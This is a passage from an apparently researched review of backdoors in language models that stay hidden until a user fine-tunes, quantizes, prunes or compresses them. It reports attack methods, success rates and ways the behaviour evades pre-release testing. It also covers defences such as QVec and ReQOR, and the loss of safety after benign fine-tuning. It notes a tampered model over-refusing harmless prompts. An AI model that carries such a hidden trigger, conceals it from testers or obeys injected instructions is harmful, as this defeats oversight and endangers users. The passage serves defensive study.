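| Learning rate cut to a fifth | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Learning rate cut to a tenth | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Adafactor instead of AdamW | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
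| SGD instead of AdamW | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gradual start, cosine decline | 17.4 | 1.1 | 11.7 |
| Gradual start, linear decline | 18.8 | 1.0 | 13.7 |

AdamW is a common variant of Adam, Adafactor is a similar method, and SGD is plain gradient descent. Of the table's 27 results outside the standard setting, only three are more than half the rate the same data gives under the standard setting, and nine are below 1%.

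The planted behaviour survived longer training fairly well. After five times as many steps, it still appeared at a rate of 31.1% on the medical data. It was much more sensitive to the learning rate, becoming less frequent at both lower and higher values. Lower learning rates may not have moved the weights far enough to reach the behaviour. Doubling the learning rate nearly eliminated it, perhaps because larger steps overwrote the behaviour or carried the weights past the region where it appears.

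The result for SGD offers limited reassurance because these models may hardly have changed. At the same learning rate, SGD usually moves a language model's weights much less than AdamW does, and few people fine-tune language models with it. The one-step experiments also used plain gradient descent, but a single step triggered the behaviour in those because the attacker had trained the model for a step of about that size.

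The LoRA result matters more in practice. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes LoRA as the standard way to customise language models and reports that people have uploaded hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters to public sites. LoRA reduced the rate from 43.6% to 8.8% in the medical test and from 12.7% to 0.2% in the programming test. The noise term did little to help here, since the rate on the medical data was 7.2% without it. However, people often use a higher learning rate with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and the table includes only one LoRA setting, so it does not show how well the attack would work across normal LoRA use.

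Gloaguen and colleagues argue that an attacker doesn't need every attempt to succeed, which is a fair point for a model that thousands of people download. Even 3.6%, or about one answer in 28, is well above the control's rate of almost zero, and advertising that often could still be worth money. But the attack is robust only in that some effect often remains, and the size of that effect depends heavily on settings the attacker does not control.

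The standard settings also often made models worse at the task they were being trained on. When the researchers fine-tuned four untampered models on each of the four datasets, the score on a matching benchmark fell in nine of the 16 cases. Training on programming exercises made all four models worse at programming. Users who kept the defaults would get the full effect of the planted behaviour, but those who noticed the drop in performance would probably change the learning rate and might unknowingly avoid most of it.

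Two other kinds of training also triggered some advertising, although the attacker had simulated neither. In distillation, the user trains the model to match the probabilities of another model, here a clean Llama. This gave advertising rates between 6.7% and 17.0%. In direct preference optimization, the user supplies pairs of answers and trains the model to favour the better one. This gave a rate of 12.0%. Without the noise term, most of these rates fell to about 1%, so noise seems to help with unfamiliar kinds of training, but the results varied widely between repetitions.

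All these robustness tests cover one behaviour in one small model. Harmful compliance was easier to trigger in the main experiments, perhaps because ordinary fine-tuning already pushes models in that direction. It might therefore be more likely to persist under LoRA or a different learning rate, but the paper does not test this.

Evidence from outside the original group is mixed. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to image classifiers, using a pattern in the picture as the trigger. On a set of satellite and aerial photographs, the attack should have stayed hidden until fine-tuning, but it worked on 97.3% of pictures before fine-tuning and only 22.4% afterwards. Concealment failed completely, so the adaptation may have been poor, and the result is weak evidence about language models. The same attack did much better on images of tissue from cancer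 patients.

Jin and colleagues also designed their own attack, which had a success rate of 87.1% on the satellite and aerial photographs after full fine-tuning. It reached 55.0% in a single LoRA run on pictures of house numbers, so LoRA does not inherently block such attacks. But the attacker has to know roughly what the user's task will be. When the user trained on handwritten digits instead of house numbers, the success rate was close to zero. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also simulate the user's fine-tuning, and report that their backdoor becomes active across a range of datasets and fine-tuning methods. Both attacks need a trigger in the input as well as the update.

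Gloaguen and colleagues trained a Llama 1B to mention the brand only after fine-tuning and only when the prompt contained a chosen word. When the word was present, fine-tuning raised the rate of brand mentions from 0.1% to between 40.1% and 68.1%, depending on the data. Without the word, the rate stayed at 0.4% or lower. Retesting the model after fine-tuning would reveal the ordinary version of the attack but could miss this one.

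### The same attack on larger chat models

Lee and colleagues repeated the attack in October 2026 on three newer chat models with 3 to 7 billion parameters: two from the Qwen family, and OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests, and the user's update was 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on the GSM8K mathematics problems. They measured compliance using 200 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts.

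| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 61.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.0% | 82.5% |

Qwen3-4B also had a clean control, whose rate rose from 0.5% to 9.5% after the same training, so most of the fragile model's rise to 61.5% came from the planted behaviour. Both versions ended up about equally good at mathematics (72.5% for the fragile model and 73.2% for the clean one), so a user who checked only the skill being taught would have seen no problem.

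GSM8K had triggered very little of the behaviour in the one-step experiments at the smaller step size, but two thousand steps on the same kind of problem triggered clearly more. When Lee and colleagues went on to train Qwen3-4B on medical questions, harmful compliance rose to 64.5%, and it rose again to 73.0% after they trained the model on programming exercises.

Before fine-tuning, one visible difference between the two models was that the fragile Qwen3-4B refused 13.2% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while the clean model refused 4.8%. The attacker's effort to preserve refusals may have made the model too cautious. This is not a reliable sign of tampering, because it comes from only one pair of models and developers sometimes make models overcautious by accident.

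### From harmful text to harmful actions

When an agent makes a tool call, it names a function, such as one that sends an email, and supplies the arguments. The surrounding software then runs the function, so the call can cause harm even if no one reads or acts on the model's answer.

Lee and colleagues adapted the objective to such actions. Whether an action is safe depends on the task and the situation, so they paired each input with a safe action for the model to take at release and a harmful one to take after an update. They used these pairs instead of training the model to imitate a reference model in general. The harmful action is always a valid command, since a malformed one would only cause an error. To plant several behaviours, they gave each its own pairs, averaged the losses, and used one simulated fine-tuning run for all of them.

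Each of their agents contained three harmful behaviours, which for the two text-based agents were cybercrime, disinformation and fraud. The examples came from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the agent uses a tool to read something, such as an email or a web page, that contains an attacker's instruction. A safe agent ignores the instruction and continues with the user's task.

The user's update was only 100 training steps of eight examples each, taken from a public collection of ordinary tool calls. In Qwen3-4B, the rate of harmful actions rose from 0% to 100% for cybercrime, from 2% to 99% for disinformation and from 1% to 97% for fraud, an average rise from 1.0% to 98.7%. In Granite-4.2-8B, an IBM model, the average rose from 0.3% to 97.3%. A single harmless update triggered all three behaviours nearly every time, and they did not noticeably interfere with each other.

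The attacker guessed the user's data more closely in the agent experiments than in the chatbot experiments. The simulation used different datasets from the user's, but they also consisted of tool calls. It is reasonable to expect someone who downloads a model to build an agent to train it on such data. The experiments do not show what would happen if that person trained the agent on unrelated data.

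The other two agents, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-8B, take a screenshot as input and choose what to click or type. Lee and colleagues took their examples from RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky situations in computer use, with categories labelled "personal", "unknown" and "phishing". A harmful action might be typing personal details into a fraudulent page. After 100 training steps on harmless screen tasks, the average rate of harmful actions rose from 10.5% to 81.6% in the smaller model and from 9.6% to 87.9% in the larger one.

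These averages are based on few cases. The test had 97 examples from 12 tasks, and the published percentages are consistent with risk categories of 41, 42 and 14 examples, with phishing the smallest. Qwen3-VL's increase in phishing from 21.4% to 100% would then be from three cases to 14, although phishing counts for a third of the average. The increases are still far too large to be chance, but their exact sizes are uncertain. Each risk category is also tied to one specific harmful action, which probably makes high rates easier to reach than if the behaviour were more varied.

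### Unfamiliar tools and imperfect concealment

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the behaviour appears in situations the attacker did not train for. They tested text agents on ASB, a separate benchmark with different tools, and screen agents on RiOSWorld categories left out of the attacker's training. Each test had 100 examples.

| Agent | Planted risks, before → after | New tools or risks, before → after |
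|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.0 → 98.7 | 27.0 → 89.0 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 0.3 → 97.3 | 26.0 → 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.5 → 81.6 | 36.0 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.6 → 87.9 | 7.0 → 41.0 |

The harmful actions spread to new situations in all four agents, though less completely in Qwen3-VL. Similarly, the chat models that learned false answers to quiz questions also gave false answers to other questions. For the text agents, the most likely explanation is that training produced a general tendency to follow instructions hidden in what they read, rather than a set of specific harmful actions. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

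The right-hand column also shows that concealment was imperfect. Before any update, Qwen3-4B took a harmful action in 27% of the ASB cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 36% of the unfamiliar screen tasks, which is too often for either agent to be considered safe.

A tester would not necessarily suspect tampering, because ordinary agents also obey injected instructions some of the time. Lee and colleagues give no results for agents with nothing planted in them. If a clean Qwen3-4B also fails in about 27% of the ASB cases, the fragile version would look like any other Qwen3-4B agent. If the clean model's failure rate is close to zero, ASB would expose the fragile one.

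The missing controls also affect the results after fine-tuning. Training on tool calls rewards an agent for making them, and this alone might weaken its resistance to injected instructions. A clean agent is very unlikely to go from 1% to 98.7% after training on 800 harmless examples, so the main result is probably sound. The rise on unfamiliar tasks is less certain, because some of it might have occurred in a clean agent too, as happened with the chat models.

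The agents also remained useful after the update. Qwen3-4B made the correct tool call in 78.8% of held-out cases from the user's own dataset and scored 93.0% on a separate tool-use benchmark. A developer who tested only how well the agent did its job would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Models of more than eight billion parameters

Gloaguen and colleagues worked with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, and Lee and colleagues with models of 3 to 8 billion. Both groups cite limited computing resources as the reason. Each round of training repeats the simulated fine-tuning, so the computation needed to train a fragile model grows in proportion to the number of simulated steps. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the whole process took about three and a half hours on one specialised processor. The most capable open-weight models are more than a hundred times as large, so an attack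 on them would need far more computing power, but a company or government could afford it.

The results so far show no clear trend with model size. Among the three chat models that Lee and colleagues attacked, the smallest had the highest rate of harmful compliance after fine-tuning and the mid-sized one had the lowest. The larger screen agent did worse than the smaller one on the planted risks but better on unfamiliar ones. The models also differ in family or generation, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size.

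Either outcome is plausible in much larger models. They have more spare capacity to store a hidden behaviour, and the input-triggered backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were most persistent in the largest models. But fully fine-tuning a very large model is expensive, so most users adapt such models with LoRA, which greatly weakened the only planted behaviour Gloaguen and colleagues tested it on. The most informative next test would be to plant a behaviour in a large model and then fine-tune it with LoRA, as a user would. Neither group has reported such a test.

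## Behaviour triggered by compression, and how large a weight change it takes

An attacker who relies on fine-tuning has to guess which data the user will choose. Compression is more predictable, because the simplest methods use no training data and always give the same result for the same weights. The attacker only has to guess the method, and a few methods are very common. The size of the weight change is also easy to calculate, so compression is a good way to study how far a model's weights must move before its behaviour changes.

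### Rounding weights and dropping terms

The usual quantization methods for language models scale the weights block by block and round each one to the nearest value on a fixed list, which has 16 values in a 4-bit format. The common formats are LLM.int8(), which uses 8 bits for most weights, and NF4 and FP4, which both use 4 bits but round to different lists of values.

Low-rank compression replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thin ones. The software first writes the table W as a sum of simple terms,

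W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with the sizes σ in decreasing order. Each term responds to one pattern v in the layer's input with one pattern u in its output. The software keeps the first k terms and drops the rest, which leaves a table of rank k.

Rounding turns many different sets of full-precision weights into the same compressed model, so models that behave differently before compression can become identical after it. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves this for standard quantization methods. A model that behaves well at full precision may therefore misbehave after compression.

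*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) first demonstrated the problem in language models. One of its tampered models, a 3-billion-parameter StarCoder, wrote secure code in 82.6% of tests at full precision and in 2.8% after 8-bit quantization. The original StarCoder scored 70.5% at full precision, so a user comparing the two there would have preferred the tampered one. The tampered model also scored 7.2% and 5.6% in the two 4-bit formats, so an attacker can target several formats at once.

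### The smallest change to one layer

In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (ICML 2026), Evans and Tanner calculate the smallest weight change that produces a chosen output. Their exact result applies to a change in a single layer.

Let W be the layer's weights and z the activations that enter it, so that the layer passes Wz on to the rest of the network. To produce the chosen output, the later layers need a different input, Wz + d. The change ΔW must therefore satisfy ΔW z = d. The smallest solution is

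ΔW = d zᵀ / ‖z‖²

and its size is ‖d‖/‖z‖. Here the size of a change means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. A layer is easy to disturb if a small d is enough to alter the output, or if the activations entering the layer are large.

The six-weight network shows the difference this can make. Its answer at (1, 1) is 1, and the forbidden answer is −5. Nothing follows the last layer, so d is −6. The activations entering that layer are (1 + k, 1), whose size is 1.41 when k = 0 and 59.01 when k = 58. The smallest change to the last layer that gives −5 is therefore 4.24 when k = 0 and 0.102 when k = 58. The training step in the earlier example changed one weight in each layer by 0.1, a total change of 0.14, which was enough for k = 58 but far too little for k = 0.

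Evans and Tanner checked the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points into four classes. They trained one layer at a time to misclassify a point while keeping the change small. Every change that succeeded was at least as large as the formula's minimum, and the closest was 0.110 against a minimum of 0.104.

The formula requires the later layers to be invertible near the current activations, so that d can be calculated from the chosen output. Many networks contain operations that discard information, and for these the method may give only an upper limit on the smallest change. Evans and Tanner found no exact formula for changing several layers at once, but they proved that allowing more layers to change never increases the total change needed.

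### A bound for any network

Their second result covers changes to any number of layers in any architecture, but it is less precise. It uses the margin γ, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The model's answer changes when the margin falls below zero. For this to happen, the change in the weights, Δθ, must satisfy

γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

where L is the network's sensitivity, the most that its list of scores can move per unit of weight change. The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the correct score falls and a rival score rises by the same amount. If the list of scores moves a distance of 1 in this way, each of the two scores moves by 0.71 and the gap between them closes by 1.41.

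Suppose an image classifier gives "cat" a score of 7 and "dog" a score of 5, a margin of 2, and L is 50. The weights must move by at least 2/(1.41 × 50), or about 0.028, for the answer to change. If the classifier has a million weights and compression alters each by 0.00001, the total change is 0.01 and the answer is certain to stay the same. If compression alters each weight by 0.0001, the total change is 0.1 and the bound doesn't guarantee the same answer.

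The total also grows with the number of weights. Changing each of a billion weights by 0.00001 gives a total of 0.32, more than ten times the limit in this example. Very fine rounding can therefore still be a large change to a large model.

In a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens. The bound applies to one choice of token at a time, but changing one token near the start of a reply can turn a refusal into an agreement and affect the rest of the reply.

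A model whose answer flips after a tiny change must therefore have had a small margin or a high sensitivity. A tester with white-box access can in principle measure both. Evans and Tanner estimate L from the model's gradients with about ten rounds of computation per input, which is practical even for networks with millions of weights.

The main difficulty with such a test is that the tester must measure sensitivity at an input where the hidden behaviour would appear, which requires some idea of what the model is hiding. In the six-weight network, the sensitivity of the answer at (1, 1) rises from 2 when k = 0 to about 59 when k = 58, but at (1, 0) it is 1.41 for every k. A high value also would not prove tampering, since ordinary networks can be very sensitive.

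The measurement also falls short of the theorem because the gradients give the sensitivity only at the current weights, and it may rise as the weights move. A guarantee would need the highest sensitivity at any weights the update could reach. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing models but do not strictly certify them.

The bound also quantifies the difficulty Bakman and colleagues had with very small gradient steps. If a change is ten times smaller, the sensitivity must be ten times higher relative to the margin.

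### How far the bound is from the real threshold

Evans and Tanner trained a ResNet18, a common image classifier, to misbehave after pruning, then compared the bound with what happened to one image. The margin was 2.55 before pruning, and the estimated sensitivity was about 564.

| Weights pruned | Size of the change | Most the margin could fall | Margin after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
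| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

The bound is correct in every row but very cautious. When the answer changed, the bound allowed the margin to fall by 72.87, almost 29 times the original margin. Put another way, the bound rules out a different answer for changes smaller than 0.0032, while the answer actually changed somewhere between 0.073 and 0.091. (The published figures for 11% pruning contradict each other, probably because of a misprint, but this doesn't affect the comparison.)

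The bound is unsurprisingly loose, because it assumes that every weight moves in the most damaging direction. Pruning instead removes the smallest weights, regardless of their effect on this image. An attacker can train a model so that compression moves it in a damaging direction, but even this tampered classifier was far from the bound's worst case.

For Phi-2, Evans and Tanner replaced the exact formula with an approximation based on gradients. It suggested that compressing from the full rank of 2560 to about 1900 would leave the outputs on their test samples unchanged. They describe this figure as a measure of sensitivity, not a guarantee. The general bound gave a more cautious limit of about 2100. Later layers were more sensitive than earlier ones.

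### Experiments with pictures and questions

Evans and Tanner also trained models to misbehave after compression. Compression activates a backdoor in these models, which then misbehave when the input contains a trigger. The image classifiers assign a picture to a fixed class when it has a white square in the corner. The language models add a planted token to their answer when the question contains a special token.

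The table gives percentages before and after compression. AlexNet and VGG16 are older image classifiers, tested here on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. RoBERTa is a small language model. Accuracy is measured on inputs without the trigger.

| Model | Compression | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8 bits | 14.8 → 91.8 | 83.5 → 82.2 |
| VGG16 | 8 bits | 12.8 → 12.8 | 86.5 → 86.4 |
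| VGG16 | 4 bits | 12.8 → 90.3 | 86.5 → 83.9 |
| VGG16 | Last layer, rank 10 to 8 | 10.1 → 96.2 | 85.9 → 85.1 |
| RoBERTa | 5% pruned | 1.0 → 99.7 | 76.3 → 76.3 |
| Phi-2 | 20% pruned | 32.0 → 99.5 | 90.0 → 64.5 |
| Phi-2 | One layer, rank 2560 to 1500 | 45.5 → 86.0 | 84.0 → 77.5 |
| Phi-2 | One layer in every block, to rank 2000 | 14.0 → 99.5 | 87.5 → 55.0 |

An accurate classifier would put in the backdoor's target class only the 10% or so of pictures that belong there. The AlexNet backdoor was therefore almost undetectable at 32 bits, but it worked on more than 90% of the pictures at 8 bits. This repeats the earlier finding by Hong and colleagues. Rounding to 8 bits had no effect on VGG16, so a training method that works on one architecture may need a larger weight change on another.

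Low-rank compression was a new way to activate a backdoor, and it worked very reliably on image classifiers. Some of the rank reductions were too small for anyone to use in practice. For a ResNet18 with 200 classes, reducing the last layer from rank 200 to 190 raised attack success from 0.7% to 99.4%, but the two matrices that replace the original would take up more space than it did. At rank 100, where compression does save space, attack success was still 99.3%.

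The theory explains why this happens. In one tampered ResNet18, most of the final layer already favoured the planted answer whenever the trigger was present, and the terms that compression discards kept the right answer ahead. A picture with the trigger had a margin of 8.21 in favour of the right answer, to which the layer's last two terms contributed 17.44. When compression dropped those terms, the margin fell to −9.23 and the network gave the planted answer. For a clean picture, the same terms contributed only 4.35 of a margin of 19.24, so its answer did not change.

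The evidence for language models is weaker. For both pruning and low-rank compression of RoBERTa, the paper reports almost complete concealment before the update, nearly perfect activation after it and no loss of accuracy. The two sets of figures are identical to the second decimal, so one was probably copied by mistake.

The backdoor in Phi-2 was poorly hidden. In the version trained for compression of a single layer, the planted token already appeared in 45.5% of answers to triggered questions at full rank. Compressing a layer in every block changed the behaviour much more sharply, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 87.5% to 55.0%, while a control model stayed at 91.0%. A user would probably notice this loss and abandon the compressed model. This backdoor was also active at rank 2000, above the estimated limit of 1900. The estimate treats each layer separately, so it may be too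 low when many layers are compressed.

### Testing one model and deploying another

In August 2026, Dardini and colleagues studied what happens when an organisation tests a model at full precision and then quantizes it for a small device. Two translation models, each with a little over a billion parameters, learned to swap "friend" and "enemy" once quantized when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian, with no trigger in the input. At full precision, neither model swapped the terms. After quantization, one model swapped 56.0% of them at 8 bits and 82.3% in NF4, and the other swapped 83.3% at 8 bits and 85.0% in NF4.

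They also trained small Llama and Gemma chat models whose summaries of political texts shifted to the right after quantization. A separate classifier measured shifts of 0.22 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shifts are relative to the full-precision models, which had been trained on left-leaning text, so they don't show how far the quantized models were from neutral.

An outside attacker may not know which format the user will choose, so Dardini and colleagues prepared models for 8-bit quantization and then quantized them to 4 bits. NLLB, a translation model from Meta, swapped 84.0% of the terms at 8 bits, 46.3% in NF4 and 5.1% in each of two other 4-bit formats. The rate for M2M100, another Meta translation model, fell from 86.4% to between 5% and 7% in all three 4-bit formats. The political shift disappeared in NF4 for both chat models and almost disappeared in the other 4-bit formats.

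The number of bits therefore matters less than how a format's list of values fits the tampered weights. Choosing a format the attacker did not expect offers some protection, but not reliably. A variant of the attack raised NLLB's rate in NF4 to 71.8%, and the models Egashira and colleagues built in 2024 misbehaved in three formats.

These results come from single training runs on artificial messages, and the 8-bit rate for NLLB varied from 56.0% in one experiment to 84.0% in another. The tampering also reduced quality at full precision, by 5 to 6 points on a standard translation score and 4 to 7 points on a knowledge test, so a strict quality check might have rejected the models.

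Testing the quantized model would have exposed the behaviour in all of these experiments. This precaution is much easier for quantization than for fine-tuning, because the tester can apply the user's exact update in advance. But many people download a model that somebody else has already quantized. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most popular collections of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded all the information needed to rebuild its file exactly from the original weights.

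After supplying two missing settings, Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of eight files from four of these collections, bit for bit. An exact match shows that whoever quantized the model did so honestly, but the original may still be unsafe, because honest quantization of a tampered original also activates its hidden behaviour.

The same problem affects LoRA adapters, which people often train on one version of a model and use with another. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes a tampered adapter that misbehaves only when the base model is quantized. Its weight statistics are close to those of a harmless adapter, so inspecting the weights doesn't help much. The proposed defence is to run the adapter on both the full-precision model and the exact quantized model the user will deploy, and compare the results.

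### Correcting the weights before rounding

A user may also try to remove the behaviour without knowing what it is. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, published a method for this in June 2026, called QVec. It builds on task arithmetic, the practice of adding or subtracting the difference between two models' weights to change what a model does. QVec first quantizes the model and records the change:

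δ = Q(W) − W

It then moves the original weights a little in the opposite direction, to W − αδ, and quantizes them again.

Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and α is 0.3. A weight of 0.34 rounds to 0.3, so δ is −0.04. The correction moves the weight to 0.352, which rounds to 0.4. A weight of 0.32 moves only to 0.326 and still rounds to 0.3. The correction therefore changes the rounding only of weights near the midpoint between two allowed values. If weights are spread evenly between the allowed values and the scale stays the same, about 23% of them will round the other way. This disrupts the rounding pattern that the hidden behaviour depends on, but it also rounds each of those weights to the allowed value farther from its original value, which may explain why the method reduces the model's ability somewhat.

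The QVec correction worked well in Yang and colleagues' tests. A tampered Gemma model with 2 billion parameters inserted a planted keyword in 92.9% of its answers at 8 bits, but in only 0.07% with QVec. In a model trained to refuse harmless requests, QVec cut the refusal rate in FP4 from 60.7% to 10.3%. It raised the share of secure code from a small StarCoder model from 2.7% to 77.0%. Against an attack designed to resist the correction, QVec reduced the keyword rate from 89.7% to 0.33%.

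The published procedure for choosing α is to try several values, keep those that preserve accuracy, and pick the one of these that leaves the least hidden behaviour. The last step is possible only for someone who already knows what the hidden behaviour is.

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, November 2026) tested QVec more fairly by fixing α at 0.3. The test covered four language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, three kinds of attack and three behaviours. Averaged over three formats, the attack success rate after QVec was never above 6.3%, even where it had been close to 100%. But scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 4.9 to 11.4 points. Adding a small amount of random noise to the weights removed nearly as much of the behaviour and lowered MMLU scores by at most 2.7 points, although a tenth as much noise often left much of the behaviour in place.

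Neither method worked well against a newer attack that distorts the scale used for rounding. QVec reduced the attack's average success rate only from 68.2% to 65.6%, and noise reduced it to 58.7%. Yang and colleagues' own resistant attack also interfered with the scale, but success against it did not carry over to this different design.

Seo and colleagues propose their own repair. It runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts and passes each layer's inputs through both the full-precision and quantized versions of that layer. It then finds the directions in which the two outputs differ most and adds a pair of narrow matrices that restores the full-precision result along those directions. These matrices have the same form as a LoRA addition but are calculated directly, without training.

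With tables of rank 32, this repair reduced the newer attack to 6.9% and raised average memory use from 2.81 to 2.90 gibibytes. A larger version reduced the attack to 0.3% but needed 4.90 gibibytes, about half as much as the full-precision model. Both versions raised MMLU scores slightly because they also undo some of the ordinary damage from rounding. The repair depends on the full-precision model behaving well, so it would preserve any fault already in that model. Seo and colleagues have not yet tested it against an attacker who knows how it works and hides the difference on harmless prompts.

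## Do models that nobody trained to hide anything fail in the same way?

Models whose training never rewarded bad behaviour after an update still often become less safe when users fine-tune them, even on harmless data. Mainly, they stop refusing harmful requests. This usually takes more fine-tuning than it does for a model trained to misbehave after an update.

### Refusals lost to harmless data

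Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and then gave them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share graded 5. One pass through the Alpaca dataset raised this rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Openly harmful data worked much faster. Ten examples raised GPT-3.5's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 50.0% in five gradient steps.

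Later studies differ on how much damage ordinary data do. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Attack via Overfitting*, fine-tuned ten models on Alpaca as a comparison for their own attack. Each model then complied with between 36% and 42% of harmful requests, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied with 38%.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect from much less data. Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 random Alpaca examples, which took about 25 gradient steps, raised its rate of unsafe replies to Qi and colleagues' requests from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

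In October 2026, Wang, Hu and colleagues reported in *Safety Offset Learning* that training on Alpaca did almost no damage to models' safety. After 300 steps, two Llama models and a Qwen model had average harm scores of 1.00 to 1.13 on AdvBench, where 1 means a clear refusal and 5 means explicit help. In a separate run on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 1.01 to 1.00.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, while Guo and colleagues changed all its weights, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. When Guo and colleagues also used LoRA with 100 examples, Llama gave unsafe replies only 2.4% of the time, less often than before the training.

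Their full fine-tuning also cut the model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%, a drop that a user would probably have noticed. LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples is a clearer demonstration, because Llama's MMLU score fell only to 65.3% while its rate of unsafe replies rose to 44.8%. Qwen's rate of unsafe replies barely changed, reaching 9.1%. Ordinary models can therefore lose much of their safety without losing much ability, but this depends heavily on the model and the training settings.

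Guo and colleagues also gave each model extra safety training on 256 examples. Before the update, the resulting models looked safer than the originals and gave no unsafe replies. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, both gave unsafe replies more often than the originals did after the same training (85.7% against 75.4% for Llama, and 72.4% against 63.6% for Qwen). Choosing the model with the better test result would therefore have meant choosing the one that was less safe after the update, although nobody had trained it to hide anything. Extra safety training on about 10,000 examples made Llama's safety more durable than the original's, but made Qwen's slightly less durable.

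### Which harmless examples do the damage

Some harmless fine-tuning examples weaken a model's refusals much more than others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's activations or gradients. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on these raised its compliance with harmful requests from under 20% to over 70%, a larger increase than the same number of openly harmful examples produced.

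Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, selected benign examples without using any harmful ones. They looked for outliers, meaning examples with an unusually strong effect on the model's own training. The table shows Llama 2's average harmfulness, which started at 1.18 on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
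|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The outliers did about as much damage as openly harmful examples, which gave a score of 3.55. Outliers selected with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also weakened safety in models from other families and in a Llama 2 ten times as large. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that take sound as input. Fine-tuning on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%.

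Many of the outliers in an early version of the selection had very short answers. According to Guan and colleagues, these have their effect because a model's first few words largely determine whether it refuses, and training on short answers mostly changes those words. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists two further explanations from recent research: safety may depend on a small share of the weights, and fine-tuning may pull a model back towards what it learned in pretraining.

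Guo and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even without outliers in the data. They picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Full fine-tuning on these still raised Llama's rate of unsafe replies to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. The choice of examples probably matters more when the training is gentler.

Wang and colleagues propose that the damage from fine-tuning depends on whether the new data contradict the model's refusals. They reworded harmless requests so that the model often refused them, then paired the reworded requests with the original harmless answers. A moderation model flagged none of these examples as harmful. After the three models were fine-tuned on these examples, their average harm scores on AdvBench were between 2.08 and 2.82.

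To test the explanation more directly, the researchers made four datasets with the same answers but differently worded requests. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four sets. After training, its harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, so the more refusals the data overrode, the more harmful the model became. Each score comes from a single training run, but the order matches the prediction.

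The effect did not spread when there was an easier way to fit the data. Two other datasets initially provoked refusals at almost the same rate, 91% and 94%, but the model trained on the first then failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests, while the model trained on the second failed to refuse only 5%. In the second dataset, the words that provoked refusals always appeared in the same place, so the model could learn to ignore them there and keep refusing elsewhere.

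This would explain why training on plain Alpaca sometimes does little damage. A well-trained model already rarely refuses such requests, so the training has few refusals to override.

### A model that refuses too much

Xie and colleagues produced the closest thing to a fragile model without simulating any future update. They trained models to refuse ten harmless questions until the models refused everything, then trained them on normal answers to the same questions. Afterwards, ten models complied with an average of 94.8% of harmful requests. Llama 2 complied with 4.4% when it was trained only on the normal answers.

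Between the two stages, such a model would do very well on a test of harmful requests, and a harmless update would then undo its refusals. Unlike a good fragile model, it would fail the first ordinary question someone asked it.

Xie and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, or fitting a few training examples so closely that the model handles other inputs badly. In an overfitted model, the loss rises steeply when the weights move in any of several directions, so a small change to the weights has a large effect on behaviour. They also found that, in such a model, the gradient from harmless answers points in much the same direction as the gradient from harmful ones, and training on either moves the model away from refusing everything.

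### Narrow training with broad effects

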